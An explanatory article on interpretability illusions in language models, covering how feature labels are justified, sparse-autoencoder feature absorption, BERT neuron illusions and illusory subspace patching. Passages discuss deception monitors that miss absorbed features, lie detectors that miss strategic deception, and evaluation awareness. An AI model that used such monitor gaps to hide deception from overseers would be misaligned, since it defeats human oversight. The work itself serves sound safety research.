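# Interpretability illusions, sparse-autoencoder failures and what feature labels mean

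## What a feature label claims, and three views of what could justify it

A feature label is a short description, such as "song titles" or "starts with S", that researchers attach to part of a neural network to say what that part represents. Such labels come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what AI systems do by examining their internal mechanisms. Most of this work is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

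One hope for interpretability is that developers could catch a model deceiving its users by looking at its internal states, even when its answers seem innocent. Watching a component labelled "deception" helps only if the component has to do with deception. Yet labels that looked well founded have failed on new data, on cases they should have covered, under experimental intervention and in practical use. Researchers speak of an interpretability illusion when an explanation of a network's internals looks convincing on one test but turns out to be wrong or much too simple. These failures raise an older question from the philosophy of mind: what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another?

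### Activations, units and the tools for studying them

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms step by step. The activation of a part of the network is the list of numbers that part produces on a given input. Researchers treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with one axis for each number. A neuron is one entry in the list, so it corresponds to one axis. A direction is any arrow in the same space, including those that lie between the axes, and an activation can point along it more or less strongly.

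Researchers often train a linear probe to find out whether activations carry some piece of information. They collect activations from labelled examples, such as sentences with singular or plural subjects, and fit a linear classifier to separate the two groups. If the probe also correctly classifies sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about grammatical number.

Activation patching tests for effects instead. A researcher runs the model on "The key on the table" and on "The keys on the table", copies part of the activation from the second run into the first, and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. If "are" is now more likely than "is", the copied part affects verb agreement.

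Neurons would be the most convenient things to label, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now suppose that a network spreads each feature across many neurons, as a direction nearly perpendicular to the others (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). A space of a thousand dimensions has only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Nobody knows in advance which of these directions to look at.

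The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Given an activation $x$, its encoder computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The result has many more entries than $x$. Each entry is a latent, and its value $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which that latent fires. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction $d_i$ for each latent that fired:

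$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes firing, which drives most latents to zero on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Designers usually fix the length of the directions $d_i$, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making latents fire more weakly and their directions longer, without making the latents any sparser. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest latents.

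These dictionaries can be very large. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes one that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, of which about 100 fire at a time. The training loss does not refer to meaning. After training, a person or another language model typically labels a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly and writing down what they have in common. Researchers also label neurons and directions, and "unit" here means a neuron, a direction or a latent.

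### Three claims in one label

A well-known latent in Claude 3 Sonnet has the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Someone who uses that label may be making any of three claims.

The label may describe what makes the unit fire, which here is text and pictures about the bridge. This could mean that the latent fires only on the bridge or that it fires whenever the bridge comes up, and people easily confuse the two. A list of the strongest examples gives partial evidence that the latent fires only on the bridge, since its weaker firings may look quite different. The list gives no evidence about mentions of the bridge on which the latent did not fire.

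The label may also describe what the unit does downstream, in later layers and in the model's output, such as that amplifying the latent makes the model talk about the bridge. In an SAE, the latent's row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it fires, while a separate vector, $d_i$, is what it adds to the activation when it does. Training links the two only as far as good reconstruction requires, so evidence about when a latent fires is indirect evidence about what it does downstream, and vice versa.

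Finally, the label may state the unit's content, meaning what it represents, in the sense in which a state can be right or wrong about something. Chalmers shows that content does not follow from firing with the example of another latent in the same model, which is active when the model is being sycophantic. A model can flatter people without having any concept of flattery, so the latent may mark a tendency in the model's behaviour without representing sycophancy.

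The field's vocabulary makes these claims easy to confuse. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside the model and for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers distinguish the two by calling the component the "vehicle" and what it represents the "content".

A naive label is one that a researcher takes from a single test, such as a list of top examples, and treats as the unit's content without checking further. This is a habit that nobody defends as a doctrine. Chalmers, for instance, writes only that a unit's firing in response to cats "suggests" that it represents cats. The habit is understandable when there are millions of latents, top examples are easy to collect, and the finished label doesn't show which test it came from.

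### When a state represents something

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science that would justify the claim about content. The state must carry information about the property it is said to represent, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

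A household thermostat meets all three conditions. Its sensor warms and cools with the room, so its state carries information about the room's temperature. The heating uses this information by switching on when the reading falls below a set point. The reading can also be wrong. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the reading goes up and the heating stays off even when the room is cold. A stone on the windowsill warms and cools with the room too, but nothing in the house uses its temperature, and it would be odd to call the stone mistaken. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) draws a similar contrast between a rock and a thermometer, and adds that information in this sense is always true, while a representation may not be.

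Harding turns each condition into something that researchers can test on a language model. For information, the test is whether a probe succeeds on new examples. Write $Z$ for the property and $h$ for the activation. The information that they share is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(Z \mid h)$ the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss is never smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that a good deal of information is present.

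Testing whether a model uses information about a property requires an intervention. The researcher changes the activation so that probes for that property lose confidence, while the outputs of probes for other properties barely change. If the model was using the information, its predictions should get worse with respect to that property. For example, if the property is grammatical number, a model that had put 99% on "is" and 1% on "are" should move towards an even split. A switch to "was" would suggest that the intervention had disturbed something else, such as tense.

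To test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects the suspected error in the model's activation and checks whether the output improves. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more grammatical, that supports the suspicion.

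Philosophers disagree about whether the misrepresentation condition belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that criteria for diagnosing representation can omit it, and Chalmers regards it more as a requirement on theories of content than as something that determines what a given state represents. Both positions allow that representations can be wrong.

### Labels need a theory of content

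A unit that passes these tests for "cat" would probably also pass them for "cat-shaped thing" on ordinary data. More tests will help, but only against alternatives that somebody has thought of. Harding grants that researchers can hold only a finite list of other properties fixed, and that some of the relevant ones may not match any human concept. If two properties always occur together in the training data, there may even be no fact about which one a state represents.

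This is the best argument for the view that labels need a theory of content, an account of which of a state's many relations to the world determines what it represents. Philosophers have proposed theories that base content on the correlations that held while the system was learning, the correlations that hold now, the way the rest of the system uses the state, or a match in structure between internal states and the things they represent.

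The choice of theory can affect whether a unit counts as mistaken, even when the measurements are the same. For example, a unit might fire during training on messages from doctors, the only people in the training data who use clinical vocabulary, and then fire after release on a message from a novelist writing a hospital scene. A theory based on present correlations will favour "clinical vocabulary" as the content, which makes the unit's response to the novelist correct. A theory based on the conditions of learning allows the content to be "doctor", which would make the response an error, but it must still explain why the content was "doctor" in the first place. Harding notes that existing theories disagree in this way, since some rule out misrepresentation when only the environment has changed and nothing inside the system has malfunctioned.

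Chalmers says it is widely agreed that neither information-based nor use-based theories can give a complete account of content. Information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use-based theories handle abstract concepts better but often don't settle which of several contents a state has. Philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches, but no finished theory is available.

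The people closest to this view state it cautiously. Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory and says that they do little to settle exactly what content a representation has. Williams and colleagues want theories of content mainly as a guide to better experiments, and doubt that a network has a single true decomposition into features.

### Labels are hypotheses about causal structure

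The causal abstraction programme of Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others studies when a simple algorithm, stated in concepts that people understand, is a faithful interpretation of a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that, for the interpretation to be faithful, the algorithm and the network must respond to interventions in matching ways.

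Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on one into interventions on the other. The central requirement is that, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention first and running the algorithm with it.

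*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task in which someone sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. A natural algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the shapes match, then $B_2$, whether the faces match, and then compares $B_1$ with $B_2$. Someone who labels a unit "the faces match" is proposing that it plays the role of $B_2$. Activation patching can test this by copying the unit's value from one run into another. If the label is right, patching a run with different faces should reverse the answer when the value comes from a run with matching faces, and should change nothing when it comes from another run with different faces, whichever faces they were.

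On this view a label is an ordinary scientific hypothesis, and a good causal test of it needs no separate theory of meaning. Researchers can hold such hypotheses to a very high standard because they can measure and alter every number inside a network, which they cannot do with a brain or an economy. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that $B_2$ also meets the three conditions on representation: it carries information about the faces, the system uses that information, and setting it to the wrong value produces a wrong answer.

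One of the two difficulties Geiger, Harding and Icard also discuss comes from a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025). If $\tau$ can be any translation, however contrived, every network that solves a task and meets some mild conditions implements every algorithm for that task. Passing a causal test therefore shows little unless researchers limit which translations they allow. They usually allow only linear ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard would also ask whether the proposed algorithm predicts what the network does on new kinds of input, and they conclude that causal role alone is not enough for such predictions.

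The other difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except on one pair of faces, which it treats as matching when they differ. A slightly more complicated algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and under that description the network makes no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler, less accurate description. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler description may predict more, or that the larger system may treat the odd response as something to correct. Both reasons go beyond causal fit on the cases tested.

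### Labels are tools

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks they can carry out on today's models. The change followed, among other things, disappointing results from the team's own study of SAE-based probes.

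The post argues that researchers in this field easily fool themselves. An SAE can score well on reconstruction and sparsity while nobody knows how much the score matters, and people can believe a plausible story about a latent for a long time if nothing depends on it. The team would therefore judge methods "via empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". The post offers no separate theory of labels, but its rule that researchers should not validate a finding purely in interpretability's own terms applies directly to them. Under this rule, showing that a vector built from test-related prompts changes what the model does counts for more than finding that a latent's top examples suggest "evaluation awareness" (the model's recognition that it is being tested).

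This view still leaves room for understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts any falsifiable prediction that follows from an interpretation as a proxy task, and it recommends exercises in which researchers try to discover a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. It also warns that, under its own method, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception entirely. Researchers can anticipate this failure only by asking what the detector is detecting, which is close to asking about content.

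### Where the views meet and where they part

In daily research, the three views require much the same evidence. Harding designed the tests for use and misrepresentation to fit with causal abstraction, and later wrote with Geiger and Icard. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains misrepresentation directly in terms of patching, in which a researcher inserts information about a property and the model becomes more likely to treat the input as having it. Williams and colleagues would judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which is fairly close to Google DeepMind's position. All three views require more than top-activating examples to justify a label.

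The three views treat a case like the novelist's message differently. Someone who wants a theory of content will ask whether the model took the novelist for a doctor or whether "doctor" was the wrong label all along. The model would be at fault in the first case and the researcher's description in the second, so the repairs would differ. A researcher in the causal abstraction programme will look for inputs and patches that separate "doctor" from "clinical vocabulary" and keep whichever description predicts more. If no possible test separates them, there may be no further question to answer. For a pragmatist, the difference is serious if the label controls who receives advice on drug doses, but unimportant if it only helps someone find the part of the model that handles medical text.

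Better tests and clear purposes will resolve many such cases, but they do not obviously supply a standard of correctness, and without one nobody can say that the unit was wrong. The same problem arises for brains. *Use and usability* (2026) supposes, for the sake of argument, that objects that happen to look like faces produce the same activity in the brain's face area as real faces do. That activity counts as a mistake only if we assume that faces matter more to the organism than face-like objects. It is harder to say what would set the standard for a language model. Developers train a model in several stages with different objectives and then give it tasks they never trained it for, and Harding observes that it is unclear which of these should count in deciding what its internal states are for.

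## Labels based on what makes a unit fire: BERT neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents

Most feature labels are based on the examples that activate a unit most strongly, so they describe what makes it fire. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether such labels still hold on different data. BERT is a Google language model that turns sentences into vectors for other programs to use.

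They took 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final-layer activation at a marker placed before it. This activation is a vector of 768 numbers, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. They treated each number as one neuron.

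The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly suggest a clear label in each of three datasets, but the three labels are unrelated. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others, so "song titles" would have been a natural label. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with dates and described events, such as an air battle in 1940 and a record contract in 2010. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases.

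To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that most activated a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences had been chosen at random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
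|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each neuron showed about 2.5 different patterns on average. More damagingly, the top sentences for random directions, which nobody expects to represent concepts, had a pattern as often as those for neurons. A clear pattern in one collection is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own.

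The samples are small, with five to eight neuron sets from each collection, and they come from the sentence summaries of one layer in one model. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the illusion occurs there too.

### Why the labels change with the data

Part of the explanation is that the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore in a different part of the space for each collection.

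Bolukbasi and colleagues also suggest why there are patterns at all. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences for a direction are often neighbours and may share a subject for that reason alone. To test this, they scored how closely each set of top sentences resembled a group of close neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. Such a difference would rarely arise by chance, but both scores are low, so closeness may not account for every pattern.

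The annotators also contributed. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics. It is a global concept if moving in a certain direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. It is a dataset-level concept if this holds only in the region that one collection occupies. It is a local concept if sentences about mathematics form a cluster but no direction leads to more of them. You can't tell these apart by looking at the top sentences from a single collection. "Song titles" looked like a global concept for neuron 221 until the other collections ruled that out.

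BERT does have some global directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five bands by how strongly a neuron fired, then counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each band. In any one collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall across the bands, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would give. The words that did so most often included "can", "is" and "that", which suggests that the global directions have more to do with very common words than with topics such as music.

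Using several datasets doesn't guard against every false pattern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Parts of its brain seemed to respond under a standard statistical analysis. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe trained on them had some success at predicting this. A routine statistical correction removes the correlations here. In harder cases the effect is well above chance, and researchers discover the problem only when they find an equally large effect in a randomized network. Such a network has learned nothing, so any pattern in it must come from the data, the architecture or the method of analysis.

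### New evidence for neuron labels

Anthropic (2023) turned from neurons to SAEs because many neurons respond to a mix of things. The standard example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such examples. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and took part in the early research on Inception v1. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to growth during training. For example, one neuron that at first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not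 contain "iy".

Cammarata says these percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. The report also says that Christopher Potts, one of the founders of the causal abstraction programme, called the post little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

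In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more systematic evidence from another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that most neurons have a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the judge only had to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text, which is easier than telling them from similar passages where it doesn't. A more demanding test used new text written from the descriptions, and some of this text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

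The results above come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs on a given token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a person would have far more labels to read for each token.

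*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron mixes software with scripture if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect in both cases.

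This recent work does not overturn the result for neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the entries of a sentence summary, whereas Tigges and colleagues studied units inside the model's layers. There, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from random directions. The recent studies also rely on interventions and predictions, so they do not support naive labels. They make it more likely that many neurons have a short, accurate description, but a list of top inputs may still be the wrong way to find it.

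### Why sparse autoencoders leave gaps

SAE latents often have cleaner top examples than neurons do. But Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that SAE training itself produces gaps, where a latent does not fire on inputs that its label covers.

Researchers already knew about feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several narrower ones. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm as long as researchers find both latents. In feature absorption, a general latent such as "starts with S" remains but stops firing on particular words, such as "short", and a more specific latent for that word represents its first letter instead.

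The penalty on firing causes this. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the model's directions for "starts with S" and "short", perpendicular and each of length 1. The word "short" starts with S, so $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$, and the activation on "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. An SAE with one latent for each direction rebuilds this activation exactly by firing both at strength 1. The penalty's sum of firing strengths, called the L1 norm, is then 2.

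Now suppose that the "short" latent has the merged direction

$$d = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which also has length 1. Firing this latent alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds the activation just as exactly, at an L1 cost of about 1.41. For this to work, the "starts with S" latent must stay off. Its encoder can achieve this by reading the direction $f_1 - f_2$, since

$$(f_1 - f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (f_1 - f_2)\cdot f_1 = 1$$

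The latent is then off for "short" but fires at full strength on other words that start with S. Reconstruction is perfect with or without this gap, but the loss is lower with it.

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version without fixing the length of the decoder directions. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present, and let $p_{10}$ be the probability that only the general one is. The expected L1 cost is

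$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. With full absorption, the cost when both features are present is 1. Fixing the length of the directions raises this to 1.41, which makes absorption less profitable but still cheaper than firing two latents.

The proof shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training will produce it. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues built a toy model with four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents on it. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction for feature 1 became a mixture of the two. The other two latents remained correct.

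Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied a little, its latent usually fired weakly when feature 1 was present and stopped firing only when feature 0 was weak. A weaker version of the pattern appeared even when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases. Replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents did not help, because merging features into one latent lets another latent be active.

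### The word "short" in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for it. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction.

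In an SAE on layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of relevant words it catches), and a perfect classifier scores 1. But the latent did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could name its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

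The component of latent 1085's direction along the "starts with S" probe is about a fifth as large as latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short", so the two latents add a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

The researchers used an ablation to test whether the model uses this component. They ran the model with the SAE in place, adding back what the SAE failed to reconstruct so that the output did not change. They then switched off one latent at a time and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, switching the latent off made no significant difference. The "starts with S" component of latent 1085 therefore led the model to answer "S".

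### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption with the ratio

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of the probe's true positives}}$$

The denominator is the number of words that start with a given letter and that the probe classifies correctly. One of these words counts as an absorption if none of the main latents for the letter fires and another latent has the largest ablation effect, exceeding the next largest by at least 1.0. The cosine similarity between that latent's direction and the probe's must also be above 0.025.

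These thresholds come from manual inspection, and the measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several latents together absorb a feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has moved the first-letter information to the position where it gives its answer, so ablations at the original word have little effect.

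Even so, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and a smaller number they trained themselves on Qwen2 and Llama 3.2. Absorption was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer latents active at a time. All these measurements concern first letters, so the rates may differ for other concepts, but training favors absorption wherever one feature implies another.

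Matryoshka SAEs reduce the incentive for absorption by nesting dictionaries inside one another and training each to rebuild the activation without using the larger ones around it. If the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one, the "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short", because the smallest dictionary has no other way to rebuild that part of the activation. Bart Bussmann and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2025, reported less absorption than in other SAEs, with slightly worse reconstruction. The incentive remains when a general latent and a specific one end up at the same level.

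### Where the error lies

Different labels fit the encoder and decoder of latent 6510. The encoder, which determines when the latent fires, roughly fits "starts with S, except in certain words", while the direction the decoder adds to the activation fits "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use such mismatches to detect absorption, though a mismatch could also have other causes.

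The model gives the right first letter for "short". The probe shows that the information is present, and the ablation shows that the model uses it. The latent doesn't fire because of a gap in the dictionary, not because the model failed to recognize the S.

When the latent doesn't fire on "short", that isn't obviously an error either. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations accurately with little firing, and not firing on "short" is a success by that standard. It is an error only if the latent is supposed to detect words that start with S, and that requirement comes from the researcher's label.

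This reasoning assumes the model has a general "starts with S" direction for the SAE to recover. The probe alone cannot show this, because it was trained to find any direction that separates S-words from other words. The second ablation is better evidence, because the component that mattered for "short" lay along a direction the probe had learned from many different words.

The same kind of gap would matter more in a latent labelled "deception". If a narrower latent, such as one for deception about prices, had absorbed the general direction, a monitor that tracked only the general latent would miss deception about prices, even though the model's activations contained the information.

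## Labels based on interventions: the dispute over subspace patching

A label based on top examples leaves open what the unit does downstream, which activation patching seems to show. If copying one direction of an activation from one run into another changes the model's answer as the label predicts, the direction can clearly affect the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the model might not represent the labelled concept along that direction, even when the patch works exactly as predicted.

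Let $a_B$ be the activation in the run that a researcher wants to alter, $a_A$ the activation in the run that supplies the new value, and $v$ a vector of length 1. Patching along $v$ gives

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

The component along $v$ now has its value from run A, and everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was.

The patch can change the output only if the two runs differ along $v$ and later layers respond to changes along $v$. The problem is that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions:

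$$v_{\text{illusory}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The disconnected direction varies with the concept but does not affect later layers. The dormant direction hardly varies across inputs, though changing it could move the output. When a researcher patches along the sum of the two, the difference between the runs along the disconnected direction determines the size of the change, which also moves the activation along the dormant direction. The summed direction carries information about the concept and affects the output. But the model does not normally use that information, so the direction fails Harding's use condition while appearing to pass a test for it.

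### A network with three hidden numbers

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden numbers using the weights $(1, 0, 1)$, and combines them into an output using the weights $(0, 2, 1)$:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Here $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The first number, $h_1$, is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, $h_2$, is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

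The hidden state is $(1, 0, 1)$ in a run with $x = 1$ and $(5, 0, 5)$ in a run with $x' = 5$. Patching $h_3$ from the second run into the first gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, so patching along that direction instead adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the first run's hidden state. The hidden state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, but $h_3$ still has its old value and the extra 4 comes from $h_2$.

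No input to this network produces the state $(3, 2, 1)$ or the state $(1, 0, 5)$, so that test can't tell us which patch is illusory. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push activations away from those that natural inputs produce. They argue that whether this does harm depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Both patched states are harmless for a claim about the output, because both give the same output as $(5, 0, 5)$. The state $(3, 2, 1)$ is misleading only for a claim about which hidden number passed the input on.

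### Name positions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 Small. They used prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

Each layer of GPT-2 has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how the model does this task. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and contributes little.

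Makelov and colleagues searched for the position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from the causal abstraction programme. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a direction over many pairs of prompts until patching along it gives the outputs that a proposed algorithm predicts. Here, patching from a prompt with the names in the opposite order should make the model rank the repeated name above the other one. The researchers learned one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer, then tested both on new names and sentence templates.

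They measured success with the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the right name. It averages about 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1. Their main metric is the fraction of this difference that a patch removes:

$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after patching}}{\text{logit difference before patching}}$$

At 0% the patch has no effect, at 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name. They also reported interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

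| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The null-space part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, so it cannot affect the output. This matrix turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so its null space contains at least three quarters of the dimensions. If the rest of the direction carries the signal, removing the null-space part should make no difference, but here it eliminated most of the effect. The two name orders also differed more clearly along the null-space part than along the rest, as the account of the illusion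 predicts. Patching the whole layer even made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

In the residual stream, by contrast, all three patches worked. Every direction there can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues defined the null space as the directions that three of the name-copying heads do not read. They also found that the heads known to write the position signal write to the patched direction.

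### Edited facts and random weights

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching a learned direction in an MLP could make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

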